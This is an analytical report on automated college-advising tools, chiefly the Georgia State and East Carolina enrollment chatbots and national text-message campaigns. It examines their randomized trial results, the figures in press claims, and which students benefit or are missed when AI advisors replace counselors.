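# Who benefits and who is missed when AI advisors replace human guidance

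## Student advising, automated outreach and how trials compare them

Student advising is the help that schools and colleges give people with choosing an education and completing the paperwork for it. In the United States, high school counselors and college academic advisors do this work. Over the past decade or so, institutions have automated parts of it, first with scheduled text messages, then with chatbots, and more recently with assistants built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The term "AI advisor" covers any automated system that gives a person guidance on a decision or procedure, even if it can't write new text. Researchers have tested many such systems in randomized trials. The results bear on whether students who get little help from family or school gain from an AI advisor, and on what they lose if it replaces a person.

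### The counselor's job and its scarcity

Much of a counselor's work is procedural, such as telling students which forms to file, where to send them, and by when. Counselors also help students choose a college they can afford or courses that count toward their degree, encourage them, and notice when something has gone wrong before they mention it. Diana Moldovan, who directs college advising at a public high school in Brooklyn, told The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, that procedural questions and reminders take time away from real conversations. Jaheem Shaw, a senior there, valued advisers who "get to know you as a person" and doubted that AI could offer the same encouragement.

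School counselors are in short supply, but two widely quoted figures make the shortage in high schools look worse than it is because they cover all grades. The first is the national average of 372 students per counselor, from *Student-to-School-Counselor Ratio 2024–2025*, a table by the American School Counselor Association (ASCA), which recommends 250. K-12 Dive, a trade news site, reported the totals behind that average as 132,270 counselors and about 49.3 million students. The second is Arizona's 570 students per counselor, which The Hechinger Report cites as the caseload of a high school college counselor. Using data from the 35 states that count the levels separately, ASCA (2026) estimated 571 to 694 students per counselor in elementary and middle schools and 195 to 224 in high schools, which now meet the recommendation for the first time.

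The other figure, that nearly one in five high schools has no college counselor, probably comes from federal civil rights data for 2021–22, in which 19 percent of high schools had no school counselor of any kind. Those schools served only about 5 percent of the country's high school students (Najarro, *What the Latest Civil Rights Data Show About Racial Disparities in Schools*, 2025), so they must be small on average. The Education Department released the 2023–24 data in August 2026 without the usual summary report, according to K-12 Dive, and people still cite the older figure.

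Counselors' time limits college advising more than their number does. In a survey by the National Association for College Admission Counseling (NACAC) and the consulting firm EAB, public school counseling departments spent 22 percent of their time on college admission, compared with 29 percent on students' personal needs and 24 percent on course schedules. Private school departments spent 51 percent of their time on college admission. At the public school share, a high school counselor with 210 students who works 36 weeks of 40 hours would have about an hour and a half per student per year for college admission if the time were divided evenly, and none in the summer.

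High school seniors who talked one-on-one with a counselor were 6.8 times more likely to complete the FAFSA, the form required for federal financial aid, and 3.2 times more likely to attend college, according to NACAC. Brookings, a research institute, describes an Education Department analysis in which students who met with their counselor were much more likely to apply for aid and receive it, especially if their parents had not attended college. Neither result proves that talking to a counselor made the difference, because students already set on college may be more likely to seek one out.

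### Where students get stuck

The FAFSA (Free Application for Federal Student Aid) long had a reputation as an ordeal, but the government has since shortened it. The newest version opened on September 23, 2026, the earliest date ever, and ABC News' *'We've simplified it'* (2026) describes it as a 15-minute application. Students still have a lot to do after filing. *Reduce Summer Melt with Evidence-Based Approaches* (Page, Nurshatayeva and colleagues, 2026) points out that some students believe their aid is final when forms or verification checks remain incomplete. Others face unexpected costs, such as a housing deposit or student health insurance. Students must also sign up for orientation, take placement tests and learn to use the college's web portals, when their high school has stopped advising them and their college may not have started.

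Some students are admitted to college and plan to attend but do not arrive in the fall, which researchers call summer melt. Page and colleagues put the national rate at 10 to 20 percent of college-intending students, and significantly higher among those from low-income families. Earlier research published by the California policy center PACE, which used data from several urban districts and a national survey, found a wider range of 10 to 40 percent. Students who do not enroll in the fall after high school are much less likely to enroll later.

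No single step is very hard, but a student has to complete all of them. If there are ten steps and a student has a 98 percent chance of completing each, the chance of completing all ten is about 82 percent. At 96 percent per step, it drops to 66 percent. A small disadvantage at each step therefore adds up to a large one by September, and first-generation students, whose parents did not complete college, are likely to have this small disadvantage. A parent who has been through college can explain that a verification request is routine, or that the deposit has to go in before the housing form. Page and colleagues add that students' doubts about whether college is "for them" can grow over the summer, and that these doubts weigh most on first-generation students and those with few friends who go to college.

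Information alone does not seem to fix this. J-PAL's *Increasing college access by making the application process easier* (2018), a poverty research network's review of randomized studies, describes an experiment in Ohio and North Carolina in which tax professionals helped families complete the FAFSA. Students in those families were more likely to file, receive aid, enroll and stay enrolled. Families who received only information about aid showed no such gains. But reminders that named a specific task raised enrollment in several places, and that finding gave colleges a reason to automate.

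### Three kinds of automated help

The simplest AI advisor is a one-way message. In this field, "outreach" means that the institution writes first, without waiting for a question. Many of these messages are nudges, light prompts that don't change a student's options or their cost. A general message goes to everyone, while a targeted one goes only to students whose records show that it applies to them. Targeting can require several offices to coordinate. At California State University, Northridge, the financial aid office lists the students who have not filed the FAFSA, and the registrar's office passes on the relevant names. Only then can the team that runs the messages send a reminder. *Scaling student support with conversational artificial intelligence* (Mata, Russell and Page, 2026) describes this process and the chatbot that the team uses, CSUNny.

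CSUNny is a non-generative chatbot, so it can send only text that people wrote or approved beforehand. Staff at the university and at Mainstay, which supplies the software, built a store of questions and answers. When a student texts a question in ordinary words, the software compares it with the stored questions and estimates how likely the best match is to be right. If the probability is high enough, the software sends the stored answer immediately, at any hour. Otherwise, it flags the question for a staff member, who replies. The question and the new answer then go into the store, so the next student who asks gets an immediate reply.

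If the threshold is high, the chatbot rarely sends a wrong answer, but it passes more questions to staff and students wait. Lowering it reduces the work for staff but gives more students an answer to something they did not ask. Either way, the design depends on staff to read the questions the software could not match. Without them, a non-generative chatbot can only offer prewritten answers, much like a list of frequently asked questions.

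A generative AI assistant composes its own answers, so it can respond to questions nobody foresaw and take account of details the student has mentioned. It can also give a wrong deadline in fluent prose. Mata and colleagues cite that risk, along with concerns about personal data, as reasons to favor Northridge's stored answers. The handover to a person also works differently, though this gets less attention. A non-generative chatbot hands the student over when it fails to find a match, but a generative assistant will nearly always produce some answer, so its designers have to build the handover separately.

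Products now mix the two designs. The Hechinger Report describes college-counseling tools, being tried at a few dozen high schools, that pair AI with answers from admissions experts or with live data on jobs and pay. The same article cites an EAB survey in which nearly half of students were already using AI on their own to navigate college applications. An assistant used this way has no access to the college's records and sends no reminders, so it helps only students who think to ask.

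### How to read a trial

Students who seek help differ from those who do not, so researchers running a randomized trial choose by chance which students are offered the program. With enough students, the two groups start out alike on average, in motivation as well as grades, and a later difference between them is evidence of the program's effect.

A hypothetical college with 2,000 admitted students offers a chatbot to 1,000 of them at random, and the other 1,000 get the usual emails and access to staff. In the fall, 830 students in the first group enroll (83 percent), compared with 800 in the second (80 percent), a difference of 3 percentage points. The same 30-student difference can accurately be described as a 3.75 percent increase in enrollment, since 30 is 3.75 percent of 800, or a 15 percent drop in summer melt, from 200 students to 170. Press releases tend to use the largest number,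 so it helps to check which one a headline uses.

Suppose that only 600 of the 1,000 students texted the chatbot back. The 3-point gain is still measured across all 1,000, which makes it an intent-to-treat effect. This is the difference between everyone offered a program and everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. Comparing just the 600 with the control group would reintroduce self-selection, because students who answer texts from their college are probably more organized. If the whole gain came from those 600, the effect on them would be 5 points (30 out of 600). An administrator deciding whether to buy the system should care more about the 3-point effect.

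Researchers often convert effects into standard deviations to compare outcomes measured on different scales, such as grades and enrollment. A standard deviation measures how much an outcome varies among students. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate *p*, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.4 when *p* is 80 percent. Dividing the gain of 3 percentage points, or 0.03, by 0.4 gives an effect of 0.075 standard deviations.

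Chance alone can also produce a gap of that size. With 1,000 students in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 3 points runs from about −0.4 to 6.4. Because that interval includes zero, the college would have to report a null result, meaning no detectable effect, even if the chatbot had worked exactly as well as it seemed to. With 5,000 in each group, the interval would narrow to between 1.5 and 4.5 points. A null result is more informative when the trial could have detected a small effect. The Northridge trial followed 8,708 students, about half of them first-generation and 69 percent eligible for Pell Grants, the main federal grant for students from low-income families. Mata and colleagues found no detectable effect on whether students stayed enrolled. The trial was large enough to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, which is 2 percentage points for an outcome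 that 80 percent of students reach, so a much larger average benefit is unlikely. The effect could still be heterogeneous, meaning that it differs between groups of students, but establishing that requires a direct test of the difference.

### Added to a person, in place of nothing, or in place of a person

What the comparison group received matters as much as the size of the effect. In the imaginary college, both groups could still reach staff. Suppose also that 70 percent of students would enroll with no help, and 74 percent with only the chatbot. The same chatbot would then have three different effects, depending on the comparison.

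| Comparison | Group with the AI advisor | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI added to human help | Staff and chatbot: 83% | Staff only: 80% | +3 points |
| AI where there was no help | Chatbot only: 74% | No help: 70% | +4 points |
| AI instead of a person | Chatbot only: 74% | Staff only: 80% | −6 points |

The 6-point loss in the last row is the chatbot's 4-point gain over no help minus the staff's 10-point gain over no help. Predicting what happens when software replaces an advisor therefore requires knowing how much the advisor helped, which a trial cannot measure if every student in it still has an advisor.

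Most trials of AI advisors test AI added to human help. The first chatbot trial, at Georgia State University in 2016, compared the chatbot with the university's usual enrollment process. At Northridge, the control group received the university's standard communications, and the treatment group received those plus CSUNny. The chatbot's own contribution was also partly human, since staff wrote its messages and answered the questions it could not match.

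Students tend to have little or no help in the summer after high school and in schools without a counselor, and the J-PAL review suggests that effects are larger in these settings. Text reminders had the largest effects in Lawrence and Springfield, two Massachusetts cities with few organizations that help students get to college, and smaller effects in Boston and Dallas, which have more. An effect measured in one city may therefore be smaller in another where students already have help.

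Trials that replace human advisors with AI are rare, in part because a college would have to take advisors away from randomly chosen students. Outside trials, AI can replace advisors without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a college might add a chatbot, find that staff get fewer questions, and two years later leave an advisor's post unfilled. This loss of other help or effort when an AI advisor takes its place is called displacement. Angel Pérez, NACAC's chief executive, told The Hechinger Report that some counselors already fear AI will replace them or serve as an excuse for larger caseloads.

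A harm of omission is a loss a person suffers because help never came, was incomplete or stopped, rather than because the advice was wrong. For example, a student might miss a deadline because nobody read the question that the chatbot passed on. The chat log contains no false statement, so finding such harms requires methods other than checking answers for errors.

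## The enrollment chatbots at Georgia State and East Carolina

The 2016 trial at Georgia State University, a large public university in Atlanta, gave colleges the first experimental evidence that a chatbot could reduce summer melt. Northridge bought its own system partly because of that result. A repeat of the trial at East Carolina University in 2018 seemed to show that first-generation students gain the most. Both chatbots were non-generative, so the trials provide little evidence of how well today's assistants answer questions, but researchers still cite them as evidence of who benefits.

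### Who took part at Georgia State

In 2015, 19 percent of Georgia State's incoming freshmen confirmed that they would attend but never showed up, according to Georgia State University (2021). The Chronicle of Higher Education put their number at 900. Timothy Renick, who led the university's student success programs, had staff look for them in national enrollment records. *Driving Student Success with Data* (Renick, 2021) reports that 278 of them had not attended any college. Of those 278, 71 percent came from low-income families and 45 percent were first-generation students.

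Georgia State worked with AdmitHub, now called Mainstay, on Pounce, a chatbot that would text incoming students over the summer. AdmitHub asked Lindsay Page, an education researcher, to help with the messages, and she agreed on the condition that the university keep a control group. Page and her colleague Hunter Gehlbach therefore tested a product she had helped design, though random assignment limits how much that could bias the result.

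The trial covered 7,489 admitted students who had given the university a US cell phone number and agreed to receive texts. About a quarter of them (1,948) had already committed to Georgia State when the trial began. The rest were still choosing or had chosen another college. The researchers randomized each group separately and assigned 3,745 students in all to Pounce and 3,744 to the control group.

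Students in the control group went through the usual enrollment process, with email and postal mail from the university, and could still contact staff. But staff had little time for each student. Bianca Lopez, an admissions counselor who was the main contact for several thousand prospective students, told The Chronicle of Higher Education that students' questions took up her lunch breaks and evenings. The trial therefore measured what a chatbot adds to the help that overstretched staff already give.

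### How Pounce chose its messages

Before 2016, most summer texting programs ran from high schools, whose counselors could not see which college tasks a student had finished. Georgia State's chatbot, Pounce, used the university's records, which the university updated regularly. Staff and researchers prepared messages on more than 90 topics, including financial aid, loans, transcripts, immunization forms, housing and orientation. For example, only students who had not filed the FAFSA got messages about it, and they could ask for step-by-step guidance.

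Page and Gehlbach (2018), in *How Georgia State University Used an Algorithm to Help Students*, explained that reminders about finished tasks could confuse students who were on track, or lead them to opt out before they needed help. Only 6.6 percent of the students assigned to the chatbot Pounce opted out, and 85 percent replied at least once. On average, students received 43 messages and sent 14. Those already committed to Georgia State received 67 and sent 23.

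Like CSUNny, Pounce answered from a set of prepared answers and passed other questions to staff. The set began with about 250 common questions from admissions counselors and grew to more than a thousand over the summer as AdmitHub staff added the counselors' replies.

The most impressive figure about staff time understates the work people did. AdmitHub's *Georgia State University Reduced Summer Melt 21.4% and Increased Enrollment 3.9%* (2017), a press release, reported that only 0.9 percent of more than 50,000 student messages needed attention from university staff. But AdmitHub employees handled some of the others, and most of the messages were probably replies to Pounce's prompts. The software gave about 1.6 automatic answers per student and passed on about 0.19 questions per student to university staff. By that count, staff answered roughly one question in nine. Georgia State's later claim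 that Pounce replied to 185,000 student questions that summer can't be right, because that is more than three times the number of messages students sent.

Some problems also needed a person to resolve them. Austin Birchell, whose parents had not attended college, was still waiting for a state scholarship when his tuition bill was nearly due. He told The Chronicle of Higher Education that Pounce helped him work out that something was wrong and told him where to find the financial aid office. He and his mother drove there and learned that his Social Security number was wrong in the records. "If it hadn't been for Pounce," he said, he might not have started that semester.

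### What changed for students

Pounce made a difference mainly for students who had already committed to Georgia State. The researchers had predicted this, because a reminder about orientation is of little use to someone who plans to go elsewhere. The table gives the results for committed students. "Yes" in the last column means the difference was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

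| Outcome | Control group | Difference with Pounce (percentage points) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted final transcript | 68.8% | +4.3 | Yes |
| Had an immunization hold on registration | 51.3% | −4.8 | Yes |
| Signed up for orientation | 88.3% | +1.7 | No |
| Attended orientation | 85.7% | +2.8 | No |
| Paid housing deposit | 63.1% | −1.2 | No |
| Filed the FAFSA | 96.5% | −0.8 | No |
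| Had aid held up for verification | 17.8% | −3.0 | No |
| Accepted any loan | 44.9% | +5.5 | Yes |
| Accepted a federal Stafford loan | 37.5% | +6.9 | Yes |
| Completed loan counseling | 42.2% | +6.3 | Yes |
| Set up a payment plan | 10.7% | +0.4 | No |
| Enrolled at Georgia State | 84.6% | +3.3 | Yes |

The FAFSA reminder, the usual example of a targeted message, had no detectable effect on filing because nearly everyone in the control group filed anyway. The clear gains were in transcripts, immunization records and loans, where students may not know about a task or may believe they have finished it.

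An enrollment gain of 3.3 points means about one more student enrolled for every 30 committed students contacted, or about 32 more among the 975 in the Pounce group. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 6.4 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from one in several hundred to one in 16. The software cost $7 to $15 per student per year, or about $210 to $450 per additional enrollment at the one-in-30 rate, not counting staff time.

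Enrollment at Georgia State rose by 0.6 percentage points among students who had not committed and by 1.2 points among all students assigned to Pounce. Neither increase was statistically significant. A college that texts all its admitted students should therefore expect much less than one extra enrollment per 30 students.

### Where the 21 percent comes from

At Georgia State, 15.4 percent of committed students in the control group did not enroll, compared with 12.1 percent in the Pounce group. The widely repeated 21 percent fall in summer melt is that 3.3-point difference divided by 15.4. The "3.9%" rise in AdmitHub's headline is the same difference divided by the control group's enrollment rate of 84.6 percent. Page and Gehlbach cited the 21 percent in their 2018 article without giving either melt rate, so readers could not work out how many students the figure represented.

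"Melt" here means not enrolling at Georgia State. Most of the control group's missing students had gone to another college, and only 4.7 percent of the group enrolled nowhere. Pounce raised enrollment at any college by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that it kept some students from switching to a two-year college, where enrollment fell by 1.3 percentage points. That may well help students who want a bachelor's degree, but it is a smaller achievement than getting 21 percent of the missing students into college, which is how some readers might take the headline.

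The messages may also serve the college's interests over the student's, because a college earns tuition from every student it keeps, even one who would have done better elsewhere. Page told The Chronicle of Higher Education that this did not worry her at Georgia State, but that predatory for-profit colleges could use the same method for recruiting.

The Chronicle also reported Page's estimate that giving Pounce to every incoming student would have led 116 more to enroll. That estimate applies the 3.3-point effect to a full class of about 3,500. But nearly half of the control group's eventual freshmen had not committed when the trial began, and the effect on students like them was close to zero. Offering Pounce to all 1,948 committed students in the trial would have added about 64 students.

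Georgia State's 2021 report gives a larger figure, a 37 percent fall in melt since 2015, and cites Page's research as confirming it. The trial can't confirm that figure because it did not compare one year with another. According to AdmitHub, melt had been rising before the trial, so some of the later fall may have been a return to normal. The university also opened a web portal in the summer of 2016 that tracked students through 14 enrollment steps. The portal may have helped students in both groups, a benefit the trial could not detect.

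The trial only weakly supports the idea that disadvantaged students gained more. Renick and Page claimed in the trade publication Higher Ed Dive in 2020 that low-income and first-generation students had made the greatest gains. By AdmitHub's count, first-generation students sent Pounce 9 percent more messages than average, and Pell-eligible students sent 32 percent more. But Pounce's effect on enrollment was similar whether or not a student's parents had been to college. On financial aid tasks, the estimated effect was about twice as large for first-generation students, but the trial had too few students to show that the difference was real. The researchers did not report a comparison by family income.

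### The repeat at East Carolina

By 2018, national text-message campaigns were failing to repeat the gains of local ones, and it was unclear whether Georgia State's result would hold elsewhere. *Proactive student support using artificially intelligent conversational chatbots* (Nurshatayeva, Page and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of a similar AdmitHub system at East Carolina, a public university in Greenville, North Carolina. The researchers randomly assigned 4,442 students who intended to enroll, half to a chatbot called PeeDee and half to a control group. Both groups received the university's usual messages about orientation, registration, housing and bills.

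PeeDee started in July, three months later in the year than Pounce, and most of its messages were general. Of its 18 message campaigns, 14 went to at least 84 percent of the treatment group. These included trivia questions and good wishes for the first day of classes. PeeDee offered only 7 percent of students help with course registration, because nearly all the others had already registered. Students sent PeeDee about three messages each on average.

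Across all students, the chatbot had no detectable effect on enrollment, registration or orientation. Enrollment in the control group was already 93 percent, which left little room for improvement. The chatbot did raise loan acceptance by 3.6 percentage points, from 55 percent in the control group. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, gave the trial's methods its top rating but found no statistically significant gain in enrollment and classed the effect as "indeterminate." Its review covers the first-generation results only as supplementary findings (WWC, 2021).

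The results looked better for the 849 first-generation students. Their loan acceptance rose by 7.8 percentage points, and registration and enrollment each rose by 3.4. The enrollment gain, about 14 students, was significant only at the 10 percent level, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.5 to 7.3 points. The abstract of the journal version, *Are Artificially Intelligent Conversational Chatbots Uniformly Effective in Reducing Summer Melt?* (2021), reports the three-point gains without that qualification.

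The 2020 paper gives no separate estimates for the other students, but we can roughly calculate them from the published figures. First-generation students made up 19 percent of the sample. If enrollment rose by 3.4 points among them and fell by 0.7 points overall, it must have fallen by about 1.7 points among everyone else. By the same calculation, loan acceptance rose by about 2.6 points among other students.

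The paper also does not test whether the effects on the two groups differed, but its published standard errors allow a rough check. The gap between the enrollment effects is about 5 points, with a margin of error of about 4, so chance is not an obvious explanation. But a third of that gap comes from the apparent fall in enrollment among other students, and it is hard to see why a few reminders would have kept them from enrolling. The gap between the loan effects is also about 5 points, but with a margin of error of about 7, so it could easily be due to chance.

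It is also unclear who counted as first-generation. Nurshatayeva and colleagues put these students at 17 percent of the treatment group in their description of the sample, but at 25 percent in their description of how students used PeeDee. The East Carolina results give some reason to think that a chatbot helps first-generation students more, but a college shouldn't plan around a 3-point gain.

### Is more borrowing a benefit?

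Borrowing rose in both trials, and the researchers counted the increase as a financial aid success. That is reasonable if a student needs an offered loan to pay the bill and has missed the step of accepting it. At Georgia State, more than 18,000 of about 25,000 bachelor's students could not cover their costs even after grants, loans, family contributions and 20 hours of paid work a week. The university drops hundreds of students from classes each semester for nonpayment, sometimes over a few hundred dollars.

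But most of the additional borrowers at East Carolina would probably have enrolled anyway. Even if every additional first-generation enrollee took a loan, that would explain only 3.4 points of the 7.8-point rise in borrowing. Among all students, borrowing rose without an increase in enrollment. For a student who would have enrolled without the loan, its value depends on how the student used the money. It might have allowed fewer night shifts or paid for a more expensive room.

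The risk is that students borrow and then don't graduate. Nurshatayeva and colleagues list six-year graduation rates of 61 percent at East Carolina and 53 percent at Georgia State, although some students who leave finish elsewhere. Renick's slides include graduating "with too much debt" among the failures that a university should ask whether it has caused. To know whether the extra loans helped, researchers would need data on how much students borrowed, whether they graduated, and how repayment went. The trials measured only whether students accepted a loan, so it is safer to treat the increase as a change in behavior than as a benefit.

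### The students without a phone number on file

The 2018 study was meant to include a second experiment, at Lenoir Community College in Kinston, North Carolina. Lenoir had about 2,700 undergraduates, and 61 percent of its full-time students received Pell Grants, compared with 34 percent of undergraduates at East Carolina. When the researchers received the data they needed to randomize students, they found that the college had cell phone numbers for only a small fraction of prospective students. They dropped the experiment and interviewed three staff members instead.

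The study could not show whether the chatbot would have helped Lenoir's students, because the college could not reach most of them, so this was not a null result. Students who have changed phones, share one, or never gave a number on a form may be among those who most need a reminder, but the study can't establish this. It does show that a chatbot program can miss students before anyone sends a message, as happened at Lenoir, the college with the most low-income students.

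Besides phone numbers, another obstacle was the lack of a working link between AdmitHub's system and Lenoir's student records. For each targeted campaign, staff had to pull a list of students from the database and load it into the chatbot, which took three to five hours. At that rate, 18 campaigns like East Carolina's would take 54 to 90 hours. Targeted messages dwindled over time even at Northridge, a far larger institution, and Mata and colleagues suggest this was because of the burden of sharing data between offices.

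Lenoir's calendar did not suit the software either. Tuition was due five days before a class began, but classes began at several points in the semester, some as late as December, so a reminder with a single payment deadline would have been wrong for many students. People also applied and registered all year, so the college could lose them in any month. Nurshatayeva and colleagues suggest that community colleges think of an "on-going pre-enrollment melt" instead of a summer one.

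Lenoir kept the chatbot after the study. Staff said they needed about six months to learn to use it well, and that students answered texts faster than emails or postcards. They also believed reminders had sped up tuition payments, though they had no comparison group. Renick (2023), in *Testimony before the House Committee on Education and the Workforce*, urged Congress to make such technology more accessible to colleges with fewer resources. Lenoir already had the software but lacked up-to-date contact details, linked records and staff time.

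The two completed trials also missed some students. Both took place at four-year universities and included only students who had already been admitted, so they did not reach anyone who gave up while applying. Participants at East Carolina were 18 years old on average, so the chatbots remain almost untested with older students returning to education. Both universities could text only students who had consented.

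Renick said in Axios' *How a chatbot boosted graduation rates at Georgia State* (2019) that the loss of students "happens in silence, one by one." Staff can see in a chatbot's logs which students opted out or never replied, but students without a usable number don't appear there. At Georgia State, an estimated 22 percent of admitted students, or more than 2,000 people, had no usable number or had not agreed to texts. The researchers received no data on these students, so the trial can't show how many made it to college.

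## National outreach campaigns that did not repeat local gains

Four years before the Georgia State trial, Lindsay Page and Benjamin Castleman tested whether plain text messages could reduce summer melt. Their results, published in 2015, helped persuade governments and national nonprofits that a few reminders could get more low-income students to college. When researchers tried the idea on hundreds of thousands of students at a time, enrollment barely changed. The campaigns' designs rule out some explanations for the failure, but not all.

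### The trials that started it

In the summer of 2012, Castleman and Page sent ten automated texts to recent high school graduates in Dallas, Boston, Lawrence and Springfield who planned to attend college, and to their parents. The texts covered tasks such as orientation, placement tests, housing forms and health insurance. According to the Harvard Graduate School of Education, the researchers had linked students' contact details to their college plans, so a text could include information and links from the student's intended college. Students could reply to get help from a counselor or financial aid advisor. The control group got only the help normally available.

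The overall gain was small. In the What Works Clearinghouse's *Summer Nudging* (2018), a review of the trial, 71.5 percent of students in the texting group enrolled in college that fall, compared with 69.6 percent of the control group, a difference that chance could explain. In Lawrence and Springfield combined, 69.9 percent of the texting group enrolled, compared with 62.8 percent of the control group. The gain in Dallas was 2.4 points, and in Boston the texting group enrolled slightly less often than the control group. A national campaign that repeated the local gain would therefore have raised enrollment by about 2 points based on all four cities, or about 7 points based only on Lawrence and Springfield.

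Two summers later, Castleman and Page repeated the trial in five cities, with a federal team advising on the wording. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Eight personalized text messages to low-income students resulted in a 6% increase* is the team's summary. Castleman later recalled in Behavioral Scientist's *Why Aren't Text Message Interventions Designed to Boost College Success Working* that similar campaigns then spread quickly, including one led by Michelle Obama. Texts were cheap and easy to send, and there was evidence that they worked.

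### Two campaigns about financial aid

*Nudging at Scale* (Bird, Castleman and colleagues, 2019) reported the largest test of the idea, two trials that together reached more than 800,000 students. Castleman also worked on this test, so the outcome can't be explained by a research team unsympathetic to the idea.

The first campaign covered 454,243 high school seniors who had registered with the Common Application, a website for applying to more than 800 colleges. About two-thirds would be the first in their family to go to college, and 43 percent had a fee waiver because of low income. In early 2016, the campaign sent emails and up to six texts urging students to file the FAFSA early, and about a third of students also got a letter. Half of the control group received basic texts, and the whole control group seems to have received emails, since Bird and colleagues write that all students in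 the winter campaign did.

That fall, 82.4 percent of the control group enrolled in college. The campaign raised enrollment by an estimated 0.3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.7. The basic texts sent to some controls do not explain the small estimate, because the gain was only 0.4 points compared with controls who got no texts.

The second trial's main sample was 185,793 students who had finished high school in 2016 and applied to college through a large state's application portal. That fall, the state agency texted 70,000 of them, and not the others, about two changes in federal rules: the FAFSA now opened in October instead of January, and families could use tax returns they had already filed. The finding that financial aid did not change comes from this trial alone, because it was the only one with data on aid.

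| Outcome the next fall | Control group | Difference with texts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed the FAFSA (indirect measure) | 43.6% | −0.6 points | −1.8 to 0.6 |
| Average Pell Grant | $1,218 | −$27 | −$73 to $20 |
| Enrolled in college | 49.0% | +0.1 points | −1.1 to 1.3 |

More than 40 percent of the students in the texting group replied, which means many of them had noticed the messages. The agency also texted current students, earlier applicants who had not enrolled, and people who had left college with many credits but no degree. None of these groups gained either.

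About 28 percent of scheduled texts in the Common Application trial never arrived, partly because of phone carriers' spam filters. Students who got all six texts were about 13 percentage points less likely to have a fee waiver than students at the same high school who got only two, and about 3 points less likely to be first-generation. A campaign aimed at disadvantaged students therefore reached the more disadvantaged among them less often. The undelivered texts do not explain the null result, because adjusting for the 72 percent delivery rate raises the estimated effect only from 0.3 to about 0.4 percentage points.

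### The College Board's brochures

The College Board, which runs the SAT, had the more ambitious goal of getting low- and middle-income students with above-average test scores to attend more selective colleges. In *A national-level informational experiment to promote enrollment in selective colleges*, Gurantz, Howell and colleagues (2020) followed 785,000 such students who finished high school in 2016 and 2017 and found that the campaign had no effect. All the researchers worked for the College Board at the time, which makes this finding more credible.

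Some students got brochures with a personal list of 12 colleges, half of them ambitious choices. Others got the brochures plus extras such as text reminders, brief advising or application fee waivers, and the largest group got only emails. The control group could use the College Board's public website but had no ready-made list. In the control group, 64.5 percent went to a four-year college. The campaign's estimated effect on that rate was 0.0 percentage points, and the confidence interval excludes a gain of more than 0.4 points.

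Some students did respond to the brochures. About a third of those with a ready-made list on the website looked at it. When the College Board offered extra free SAT score reports, which many colleges require from applicants, students sent 9 percent more reports. But the additional reports went to more selective and less selective colleges alike, and enrollment stayed the same.

The College Board's campaign was partly inspired by a 2013 study in which Caroline Hoxby and Sarah Turner mailed similar information and fee waivers to high-achieving, low-income students. The typical SAT score at the colleges students attended rose by 15.5 points in that study and by 2.7 points in the College Board's most comparable group. These results don't clearly conflict, because the difference of about 13 points has a margin of error of about 15. The 2013 estimate was too imprecise to show what a national campaign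 could achieve.

### One idea, two senders

*Digital Messaging to Improve College Enrollment and Success* (Avery, Castleman and colleagues, 2020) came closest to comparing a national campaign with a local one. It reports two simultaneous trials. Both texted students from the spring of their junior year through the summer after graduation and let them reply to an advisor.

| | National version | Texas version |
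|---|---|---|
| Students | 70,285 in 745 high schools | 21,001 in 72 high schools |
| Apparent sender | The College Board | The student's own counselor |
| Who replied | Remote advisors, each with several thousand students | School counselors, by text or in person |
| Frequency | About monthly | Every one to two weeks |
| Comparison group | A text every two months, with automated replies | Usual counseling; 18% got some texts |
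| Effect on FAFSA submission (whole school) | −0.5 points (−1.7 to 0.7) | +9.0 points (3.3 to 14.7) |
| Effect on college enrollment | −1.4 points (−2.6 to −0.2) | +1.7 points (−1.2 to 4.6) |

The national version seems to have slightly reduced enrollment, which was 60.8 percent in the control group. Avery and colleagues suggest that advisors, whose training stressed long-run success, may have encouraged some students to wait until they had a plan they could afford. If so, the lower enrollment might reflect good advice, but the trial has no data to confirm or rule this out.

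In Texas, the texts clearly helped students complete the early steps, and applications to the state's public colleges also rose by 8 points. The effect on enrollment is much less certain. The two versions differed by 3.1 points on enrollment, with a margin of error of about 3.2, so the Texas version clearly did better only on the FAFSA.

The Texas gains also went to an unexpected group, students with a grade average below 3.0 whose families earned too much for free or reduced-price school meals. Their enrollment rose by 8.5 percentage points, from 36 percent. More low-income students with similar grades took the SAT and applied to college, but their enrollment rose by only 1 point, which chance could explain. High-achieving, low-income students did not gain. Avery and colleagues call these results exploratory because they chose the groups after starting the analysis. Even so, the Texas campaign,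 the most successful of these, provides no evidence that texts raised enrollment among low-income students.

### What the researchers varied at random

An explanation is strongest when researchers randomly assigned the feature in question. Bird and colleagues randomly assigned the wording of the messages, the channel and the offer of an advisor. The table shows how each affected college enrollment in the Common Application trial.

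| Feature | Compared with | Effect (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording about financial benefits | Control group | +0.4 | 0.0 to 0.8 |
| Wording about the student's identity | Control group | +0.1 | −0.3 to 0.5 |
| Wording that prompted a plan | Control group | +0.3 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| Emails and texts | Controls without texts | +0.4 | 0.0 to 0.8 |
| Emails, texts and a letter | Controls without texts | +0.4 | 0.0 to 0.8 |
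| Offer of one-on-one advising | Same wording without the offer | +0.7 | −1.1 to 2.5 |

Better wording or a different channel would not have made the campaign succeed. In the state trial, infographics did no better than plain text. Bird and colleagues compared early and later messages only among students already in college, and found little difference.

The advising result is much weaker evidence. Only 2,000 students were offered advising, because advisors are expensive, and just 11.6 percent of those who received texts replied, some only to opt out. The confidence interval includes a gain as large as the average in the 2012 trial. The abstract's statement that access to advising made no difference therefore means only that the trial did not detect one. Larger trials of remote advising provide better evidence.

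### What they proposed afterward

Bird and colleagues suspect that students paid less attention to a national organization than they would have to a school or local nonprofit. The Texas results fit this, as do the opt-out rates, which were about 10 percent in the national version and 3 percent in Texas. But the Texas version also sent messages more often and based some of them on whether the student had filed the FAFSA, and students there had counselors in their schools. Avery and colleagues say the two trials don't allow a causal comparison. An earlier trial in Albuquerque randomized whether students heard from a high school counselor or one at the University of New Mexico, but both senders were local. Hispanic men responded particularly well to the university. To isolate the effect of a familiar sender, researchers would have to send identical messages from a national organization and from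 a student's own school.

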